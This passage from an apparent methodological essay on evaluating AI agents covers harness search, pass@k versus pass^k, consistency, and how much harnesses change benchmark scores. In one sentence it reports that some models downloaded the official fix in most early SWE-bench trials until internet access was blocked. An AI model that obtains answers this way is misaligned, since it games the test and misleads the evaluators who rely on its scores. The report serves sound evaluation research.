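Harness search came last among the four methods in both columns. With access to the tests, it seems to gain more than 11 points over the starting harness, but parallel sampling gains 14 without changing the harness. On single attempts, harness search raised the success rate by only 2.1 points, so most of its apparent gain came from having five attempts.

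Comparing the two methods at equal budgets can undervalue a harness search if the harness will be used many times. Parallel sampling needs five attempts on every new task, whereas a team runs the search once and can then make single attempts. But this helps only if the better harness also works on new tasks. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, chose a harness using 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The three models' average was 63.2% before and after. Doubling the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help.

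The transcripts suggest that this happened because many of the changes recorded facts about particular tasks, especially when the system revised the harness for one task at a time. For example, on a task to count the tokens in a dataset, the system wrote the dataset's settings and column names into the prompt. Such notes save time on that task but don't help with others.

The critique is convincing about how to test a harness search, but less so about whether harness search works. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of several points. It also used a different search method from *Meta-Harness*, with five or ten rounds instead of about 20. The complaint about reusing tasks applies only to the Terminal-Bench results in *Meta-Harness*, since the classification and maths scores came from new tasks.

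Other researchers have found gains on new tasks. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes an optimized harness for searching the web with text and images. The developers finished it before running the test. With a limit of 15 searches and page views per task, the optimized harness scored 28.6%, slightly more than the original did with a limit of 30. It also improved results on three other search benchmarks.

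Newer work uses some of these safeguards. *HarnessFlow* (2026) fixes the number of revisions and takes its final score from separate tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, keeps the final tasks out of the environment where the model works, so the model can't look at them.

### Where changing the harness helps

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a model with only a command line can already solve most of the tasks it is capable of solving. So they also tried games, where agents must work out unfamiliar rules and get frequent feedback. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent scores higher if it wins with fewer actions. With the same limit of 2,000 actions per game, letting the agent revise its harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1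 to 38.2.

Much of this gain came from tools the agents wrote for themselves. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare small symbols but kept misreading their size. When it could only take notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and cleared all six levels in 256 actions. The gains were smaller in a second set of games with a 12-hour limit, where Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's rose from 45.9 to 49.8. The agents revised their harnesses separately for each game, so these results show that revising a harness can help with the task at hand, but they don't show that the new harness would work elsewhere.

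A better harness can let a model solve tasks it could never solve before, or it can make the model succeed more often on tasks it already solves occasionally. To see which had happened, *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) optimized harnesses with the *Meta-Harness* method and then gave each agent up to 128 attempts per task. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the optimized harness mostly made GPT-OSS-20B succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. Its success on a single attempt rose by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. With 64 attempts, the gain shrank to 3 points and the larger model led by 4. Of the 53 tasks the smaller model had solved at least once in the original harness, it still solved 49 in the optimized one, and it solved 7 new ones.

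A harness can add new successes when it gives the model information it couldn't reach before. Questions in HotpotQA require facts from several documents, and one was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched for the question again instead of the name it had just found, so Qwen3-8B never saw the right document in 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for the name, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But on the questions labelled hard, optimizing the harness hardly increased the share that Qwen3-8B solved at least once, and the larger Qwen3-32B still solved more of them.

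The harness's measured gain can therefore depend on the number of attempts. A team that makes one attempt per task would gain the full 25 points on LawBench from the new harness. If the team can make 64 attempts and reliably recognize a correct answer, it would gain very little from the new harness and would do better with the larger model.

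## How many tasks, trials and harnesses a claim needs

As the LawBench results showed, succeeding on a single attempt is different from succeeding on at least one of 64. An evaluator has to choose between such measures based on how people will use the agent, then divide a limited number of trials among tasks, repeated attempts and harnesses based on what they want to claim.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

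The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, while $\text{pass}^k$ is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

At 75% per attempt and $k=3$, pass@k is 98% and $\text{pass}^k$ is 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and $\text{pass}^k$ for agents that have to be consistent. A programmer who asks for three fixes and tests each one can rely on the 98%. That figure doesn't apply to a shop whose agent issues refunds, because a customer who gets a wrong refund has no other attempts to choose from. The shop needs the ordinary pass rate of 75% to know what share of customers will get the right refund, and $\text{pass}^k$ if it wants to promise that the agent will handle the same request correctly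 every time.

The gap can be just as wide in practice. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of operations research (planning how to use limited resources), DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code attempted 107 tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. On the 34 hardest tasks, the counts were 11 and 1. The pass rate alone would not have revealed this inconsistency, because its standard deviation across the three runs was at most 6.5 points at any difficulty level.

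Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain how to estimate both measures when an agent passes $c$ of $n$ trials on a task. For $\text{pass}^k$, the method is the one Kelly and colleagues used for $\text{pass}^4$ in *Humanity's First Exam*. For pass@k, the evaluator subtracts from 1 the chance that $k$ trials drawn from the $n$ are all failures:

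$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If the agent passes four of five trials, the estimate of $\text{pass}^3$ is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% pass rate would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates $\text{pass}^3$ on average.

The evaluator should calculate pass@k and $\text{pass}^k$ for each task and then average them. Suppose an agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half. Its pass@3 and $\text{pass}^3$ are both 50%, but putting its overall pass rate into the formulas $1-(1-p)^3$ and $p^3$ would give 88% and 13%. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were partly like this.

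Comparing the measures can also show what kind of improvement occurred. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points across all five business areas. With five attempts, the two versions' success rates no longer differed significantly, and with 20 they were almost identical. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, much as the optimized harness did on LawBench.

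### How consistent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an earlier check for errors. It measured consistency on each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of the five trials that the agent passed. This is 1 when all five trials have the same result, 0.36 when four do, and 0.04 when three do.

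Average consistency was low for every model and had improved little over two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that doesn't necessarily make them better, since an agent that fails every trial gets a perfect consistency score. The measure also slightly overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each trial would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five trials can't split evenly.

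Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it, so this randomness alone can't explain the variation. They also reworded the instructions the way hurried users might, with typos and abbreviations. This made several models do much worse on GAIA, a drop that repeating the tasks in identical words would not have revealed.

Measuring consistency precisely takes more than five trials. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their questions 64 times. Their estimates of consistency settled after 8 to 16 trials on structured tasks and after 32 or more on complex reasoning.

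### Why more trials don't replace more tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs $M$ tasks $N$ times each and wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{w}{MN}$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the agent's true success rate differs between tasks, and $w$ measures how much results vary between trials of the same task. Running more trials per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

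In a simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and averages 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 trials as 400 different tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. Even with unlimited trials on those 20 tasks, the standard error would be about 7 points.

This mistake is easy to make, even in a paper about this kind of uncertainty. Mustahsan and colleagues first give an error formula that divides by the total number of trials. They later give the correct two-part formula and use it to show that 100 tasks with four trials each are much better than 10 tasks with 40. If $\tau^2$ is five times $w$, the standard error is 68% lower. By the same formula, one trial on each of 400 tasks would lower it further.

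The number of tasks also limits how small a difference an evaluator can detect. If two agents each pass about half the tasks and their results correlate at 0.5, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly 10 points with 100 tasks and 5 points with 400. With the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests for a first evaluation, the margin is between 14 and 22 points, so only large changes will show.

Repeated trials are more useful when the claim is about a fixed set of tasks. A company might care only about one nightly report and want to know which of several agents writes it best. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If real differences between agents account for a share $s$ of the variance in single-run scores, the average of $n$ runs has a reliability of

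$$\frac{ns}{1+(n-1)s}$$

With $s=0.4$, six runs of each agent give a reliability of 0.8. The evaluator has to estimate $s$ within one task, because pooling scores across tasks would make differences in task difficulty look like differences between agents.

### Signal and noise depend on the claim

Harnesses need the same treatment as tasks if the claim is about models in general. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this means for existing leaderboards. They mainly used 29,923 trials from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses. They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They also checked some of their conclusions on Harbor-Index, the Harbor project's set of 82 tasks.

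They call the differences an evaluator wants to measure "signal", and any other variation that could change the conclusion "noise". Suppose a model does unusually well in one harness. This is signal for a buyer choosing a model-harness pair, but noise for a researcher ranking models, because the advantage may disappear in another harness. If a harness raises every model's score equally, their ranking doesn't change, but a claim that one of them has passed a safety threshold could be wrong.

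Reliability is signal divided by signal plus noise. When every model runs on the same $n_T$ tasks in the same $n_H$ harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_H}}$$

The signal, $\sigma_M^2$, is the variance in the models' overall ability. The next two variances measure how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task ($\sigma_{MT}^2$) and from harness to harness ($\sigma_{MH}^2$, the interaction). The residual, $\sigma_e^2$, covers everything else, including luck in a single trial. Hardy and colleagues measure ability in log-odds, a scale on which the residual for a pass-or-fail result is fixed at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

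Suppose the other variances are 1 for models, 1 for the model-by-task interaction and 0.5 for the model-by-harness interaction. The last column of the table gives the chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming normally distributed abilities and errors.

| Harnesses | Tasks | Trials per model | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 | 80% |
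| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |
| 3 | 33 | 99 | 0.81 | 86% |
| 7 | 14 | 98 | 0.85 | 87% |

With one harness, the 0.5 stays in the denominator however many tasks the evaluator adds, so reliability can't exceed $1/1.5$, or 0.67. Using three harnesses cuts that term to 0.17. Going from three to seven helps much less, and each additional harness takes work to set up.

### What the leaderboards can support

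Hardy and colleagues estimated these reliabilities for each of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking models | Ranking models with unlimited tasks | Ranking pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
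| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The nine benchmarks rank model-harness pairs reliably, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994, but for ranking models the range is 0.148 to 0.841. By the same calculation as before, a reliability of 0.148 gives a 63% chance of putting two models in the right order, compared with 50% from guessing. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web has almost seven times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard but is the least reliable of the nine for ranking models.

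The high figures for model-harness pairs are less impressive than they look, because differences between harnesses count as signal. If one harness is much better than another, many pairs are easy to rank, but two pairs next to each other on the leaderboard may still be impossible to tell apart.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. A harness can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. In the pooled data, these task-specific effects had an 84% probability of varying more between harnesses than between models.

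Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings, and on several benchmarks their reliability is close to zero. These leaderboards are therefore a poor way to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

### How far to trust these estimates

Estimates of agreement between harnesses are very uncertain for individual benchmarks. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. Those two benchmarks probably differ, but more data could easily change the order of the benchmarks ranked between them.

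Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark each. Many model-harness pairs are also missing. USACO has 13 models but only 14 model-harness pairs, so almost no model ran in both harnesses, and we can learn very little from its figure for ranking models. Repeated runs are rare too, so the residual mixes luck with real effects.

These data may exaggerate the problem, because most of the benchmarks pair a general harness with one built for that benchmark, and two general harnesses might agree more. Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, even if the benchmark is good. I would therefore not apply any of these numbers to another set of agents. I am more confident that there is a limit to how much adding tasks can help, since this follows from the formula whenever models respond differently to different harnesses.

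### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A model can suit one benchmark just as it can suit one harness, so a claim about agentic work in general has to hold across benchmarks too. For a claim this broad, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over nine. This assumes the benchmarks are about equally informative, which they are not. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other. A shop that only wants to know how well an agent handles refunds doesn't need the extra breadth.

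Spreading tasks out can save a lot of money. The full set of evaluations cost more than \$47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection would be about as reliable for \$19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for \$8,144.

They also ranked the models on random samples of tasks and compared each ranking with the full one. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.93, and the top model matched the full ranking's in 83% of samples. With five tasks, these figures fell to 0.79 and 64%. Some agreement is automatic because the full ranking includes the sampled tasks, and a sample can reproduce the full ranking's mistakes.

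In the Harbor results, Shi and colleagues also found that three representative tasks per benchmark nearly recovered the ranking of their 16 agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.923 across 52 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.99 on WideSearch, where the tasks are similar, and 0.75 on CyberGym, where they are more varied. The agents were model-harness pairs, which are easier to rank correctly than models. Their models also ranged in strength from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and three tasks would probably rank 16 agents of similar strength much less accurately.

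Many benchmarks also overlap. Shi and colleagues picked 12 of their 54 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. A correlation of 0.7 is high enough to identify the stronger agents, but not to tell which of two similar agents is better. Hard benchmarks were not always the most informative. The results of BigCodeBench, a difficult coding test, were largely predictable from other benchmarks, while those of FinanceAgent and LabBench were not. An evaluator adding a benchmark should therefore look first for a different kind of work, then for harder tasks.

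### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team can run 300 trials for each of two models, A and B. The best plan depends on the claim the team wants to make.

| Claim | How to use 300 trials per model |
| --- | --- |
| A works better than B in the harness we use | 300 tasks in that harness, one trial each |
| A is the better model for this kind of work | 100 tasks in each of three harnesses, one trial each |
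| A is the better model across many kinds of work | 20 tasks from each of five benchmarks, in each of three harnesses |
| A is more likely than B to handle the same request correctly five times in a row | 60 tasks in one harness, five trials each |

As a rule, the team should use at least three harnesses if the claim is about models, and several benchmarks if the claim covers many kinds of work. It should spend the rest of the budget on different tasks, with one trial each. Repeated trials are worth running when the claim is about consistency or when there are no more good tasks to add.

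If money is left over, the team can use its first results to estimate the terms in the reliability formula and see which addition would remove the most noise for the price. In the invented example with three harnesses and 33 tasks, running those tasks in a fourth harness would take 33 more trials per model and remove about three times as much noise as using those trials to run 11 new tasks in each of the three existing harnesses.

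## How much the harness has mattered in controlled comparisons

Running every model in several harnesses is worthwhile only if harnesses change scores enough to matter. Published comparisons seem to disagree. In one, switching harnesses changed a model's accuracy by 28 points. In another, it changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness. Both can be right, because the studies compared different models and harnesses, gave the agents different amounts of time and context, and reported different statistics.

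### Comparisons with large effects

The 28 points come from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, in which Jason Starace (2026), who is not the lead author of PaperBench, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 of GAIA's general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each. One harness was ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In another, the model took turns as a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out.

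On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 84% excludes 43 of 258 attempts because they ended in an error involving Anthropic's interface. If those count as failures, the score falls to 70% and the gap to 14 points. The error tended to occur after the harness dropped an earlier web address from the context, which is more likely in long attempts. The excluded attempts were probably harder than average, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

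ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses. It had a web browser instead of a search function, and it had no text editor. So only a comparison between the other two shows the effect of changing the loop while keeping the tools the same. The table gives accuracy on the harder level, excluding attempts that ended in a technical error.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Gap between the last two |
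| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% | 27.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 4.3 points |

With the same tools, Opus's gap almost disappears, but Haiku's is still over 27 points. The loop alone can therefore matter a great deal, though in this study it mattered mainly for the weakest model.

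The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has even larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues compare its results for two harnesses on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, which is built for fixing code, and 34% in the leaderboard's general harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Kapoor and colleagues kept the general harness's setup the same on every benchmark to see how much scores drop without a specialized harness. On these tasks, scores dropped by about half or more.

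Epoch AI's essay on benchmarking reports smaller differences between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The study *How good is your harness?* estimated the effects of models and harnesses separately on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found that picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model.

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim that the harness often matters more than the model when models of similar strength do long tasks. They took three models close together on a coding leaderboard and ran each one twice in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

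| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness never shortened the history or retried a failed tool call. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked the model's work, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Switching harnesses changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

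### Comparisons with small effects

The Harbor project's study is the largest to find that the model matters more than the harness. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in its developer's own harness and in the command-line harness Terminus-2. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) also found, using two leaderboards, that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Simply adding a model's effect to a harness's effect predicted the scores of new model-harness pairs to within 4 to 7 points.

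In February 2026, METR compared two products, Claude Code and Codex, with its own general harnesses. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one the model rates highest. METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each product gave a longer time horizon than METR's harness. Claude Code did in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant.

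The products might have needed more tokens than METR's harnesses. Opus's results in Claude Code were still improving near its limit of 8 million tokens, but when METR raised the limit to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. The products may still have been at a disadvantage because they are built for working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended by offering to do more, although no user was present. Time horizons are also imprecise, so there could be a fairly large difference that isn't statistically significant.

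Vats and Golev ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. They reported a 40-fold difference between harnesses in tokens per solved task, although each model's success rates were within 8 points of each other. OpenCode appeared to use the most tokens and Goose the fewest, but the ratio is hard to believe. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figures work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode, and a harness that sends its instructions and history with every call should need far more than 750. Vats and Golev mention differences in how harnesses count tokens as one possible cause, though they think the ratio holds up. OpenCode and OpenHands, which report tokens in the same format, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

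None of these studies shows how much a score varies between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs exactly. They blocked internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their early trials.

On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model and harness typically changed the result on 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Four of the models also ran on a larger set of about 445 tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code is an elaborate product and mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line.

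Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. Its responses sometimes hit the length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt the model to continue. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

Costs also varied, though by much less than 40 times. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, and Claude Code's success rate was not detectably higher. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But sending fewer of these tokens doesn't always reduce the total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because the history grows with every step,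 mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) extends this to longer work, with 36 tasks in AI research and development. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's native harness. No model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the models ranked in the same order in all three harness setups.

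### What the worst harness lacks

Most of the large gaps between harnesses occur when one lacks something the task needs, while most of the small ones occur between finished products. *FromPitch2Board* (2026), a test in which agents manage a football club, includes both kinds of comparison. It ran two models in Claude Code, Codex, Pi and a basic harness that keeps no session history. The four harnesses were 0.48 apart on the benchmark's standardized scale for one model and 0.41 apart for the other. Without the basic harness, the gaps shrink to about 0.13 and 0.22.

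A poor connection to the benchmark can also make a good harness look bad. Liu and Han cite a test in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A gap that large shows that the connection matters, but it reveals little about the harness's design.

Tight budgets can turn a modest difference between harnesses into a large one. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that moving OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the models could do the work in Terminus-2 but had been running out of time. METR's larger budget made no difference, probably because 8 million tokens was already enough for most of what the agent could do.

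Limits on context have a similar effect. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of a harness in a 20,480-token context window. The first kept the full conversation, while the second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent got stuck. The first solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72. With a much larger window, the two did about equally well on the same benchmark.

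Shortening the history can hurt performance even when there is plenty of room in the context window. On ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs from scratch, *Beyond the Model* found that adding context compression lowered the scores of two strong models by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The agents apparently lost details of the requirements that they needed later.

These differences have more chances to appear in long tasks, which fill the context and use up the budget. But *Beyond Final Scores* shows that length alone doesn't guarantee a large effect.

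### Small samples and the largest gap

Luck alone can produce a gap of several points. Suppose that repeating a run changes the result on a share $f$ of $n$ tasks, and that each change is equally likely to be from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The difference between the two runs' scores then has a standard deviation of

$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With Liu and Han's 13% and 45 tasks, this is 5.4 points. If someone ran three identical harnesses once each, the best would beat the worst by about 6 points on average. This gap would be nearly the same with Vats and Golev's 50 tasks, so most of the differences of 0 to 8 points they found could be luck.

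Reporting the largest gap adds to the problem. Epoch AI's 11 and 15 points are the largest differences that changing the harness made for each model. Starace's 28 points is the largest of ten gaps, one for each model at each level, and GPT-5.5's gaps were only 4 and 6 points. Averages can understate the effect of the harness, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode was the worst choice by 8 to 9 points in one case and the best in another, where it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Averaging over models would hide both results.

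To judge whether a harness is better in general, a developer needs the average gap across models, with an interval around it. A buyer who has already chosen a model needs the gap for that model, measured on enough tasks to rule out luck.

### When the models are equally strong

Harbor's result doesn't contradict the claim by Zhang and colleagues, because Harbor's models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. With models so far apart in ability, the choice of model would matter more than the choice of harness, almost regardless of the harnesses used. A fairer test needs several models of similar strength and several harnesses.

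In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues published the scores of ten models in seven harnesses on their general tasks. Eight of the models had broadly similar scores, while Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B usually scored well below them. One can calculate the average gap between a model's best and worst harness from the published scores, as well as the average gap between a harness's best and worst model.

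| What the comparison includes | Average gap between harnesses | Average gap between models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten models, seven harnesses | 9.9 points | 20.0 points |
| The eight similar models, seven harnesses | 6.6 points | 6.7 points |
| The eight similar models, without Nanobot | 4.5 points | 6.8 points |

Among similar models, the harness mattered about as much as the model. Nanobot was the worst harness for five of the eight models, and without it, the model again mattered more than the harness. This grouping relies on the same scores it is meant to explain, so the table is only a rough test. Still, it shows that adding two weak models or removing one weak harness can change whether the model or the harness seems to matter more.

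The models in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment may have been too similar, which is the opposite of the problem with Harbor's. If their results varied between runs as much as Liu and Han's did on hard tasks, the scores of three identical models would have differed by about 3 points in each harness. The actual gaps were 2.5, 3 and 5 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite as evidence of an interaction that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. But six reversals would occur 47% of the time if each harness put the three models in a random order.

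The harness gains of 8.5 to 13 points are unlikely to be luck, so the harness did matter more than the model in this experiment. But the paper's headline result, that variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, is so high largely because the models hardly differed.

Results for the three leading models on Harbor-Index, the project's set of 82 hard tasks, are evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim. Changing the harness moved the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.4 to 8.5 points, while the models were 8.5 points apart in Terminus-2 and 14.6 apart in their native harnesses. Zhang and colleagues could reply that these models aren't similar enough, but they acknowledge that they have no test of similarity that is independent of the harness. Without one, it is hard to say what result would refute their claim. The evidence supports a weaker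 version, that the harness can matter as much as the model when the models are close and at least one harness is poor.

### Whether stronger models need less help

The harness's effect differed between models, and the gap on the harder questions was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models. Starace had predicted that the harness would matter more for weaker models, and Epoch AI's essay reports that pattern, but this result contradicts it.

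However, that failure depends on the comparison with ReAct, and therefore on the difference in tools. Between the two harnesses with the same tools, Haiku's gap was about ten times as large as Sonnet's or Opus's, which fits the prediction. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was much stronger than Sonnet, also had a larger gap than Sonnet, which doesn't fit. Starace's data therefore don't settle the question.

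*Beyond the Model* has better evidence because it tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength in both mini-SWE-agent and the richer OpenCode. On bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little, those in the middle more, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by only 0.6 points.

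The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. A complicated harness probably helps only when the model is strong enough to use it and the task is hard enough that the model fails without it. If so, the benefit would move to harder tasks as models improve, instead of disappearing.

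All ten models ran with their thinking mode off, which may have increased their dependence on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off thinking for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did slightly better in the two richer harnesses. The 11-point drop amounts to five of 45 tasks, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Whether models do best in their native harness

Developers often fit their models and harnesses to each other, so a model should do best in its own developer's harness. The results on Harbor-Index seem to confirm this. GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.4 points higher in Gemini CLI. The other six models, all from developers that didn't make Claude Code, averaged 5.1% in Claude Code and 5.9% in Terminus-2.

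But Terminus-2 is a weak baseline on these tasks. It has no built-in tools for images or web pages, and its agents ran out of time on 42% of trials, compared with 26% in the other harnesses. GPT-5.5's lead is also only seven tasks, with one trial per task.

Native harnesses have little or no advantage over stronger general harnesses. METR found none for Claude Code or Codex. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent on 391 tasks, but the lead in Claude Code was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, the model did no better in Claude Code than elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of those tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. In *Harness-Bench*, Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven harnesses for all three GPT-5.6 models.

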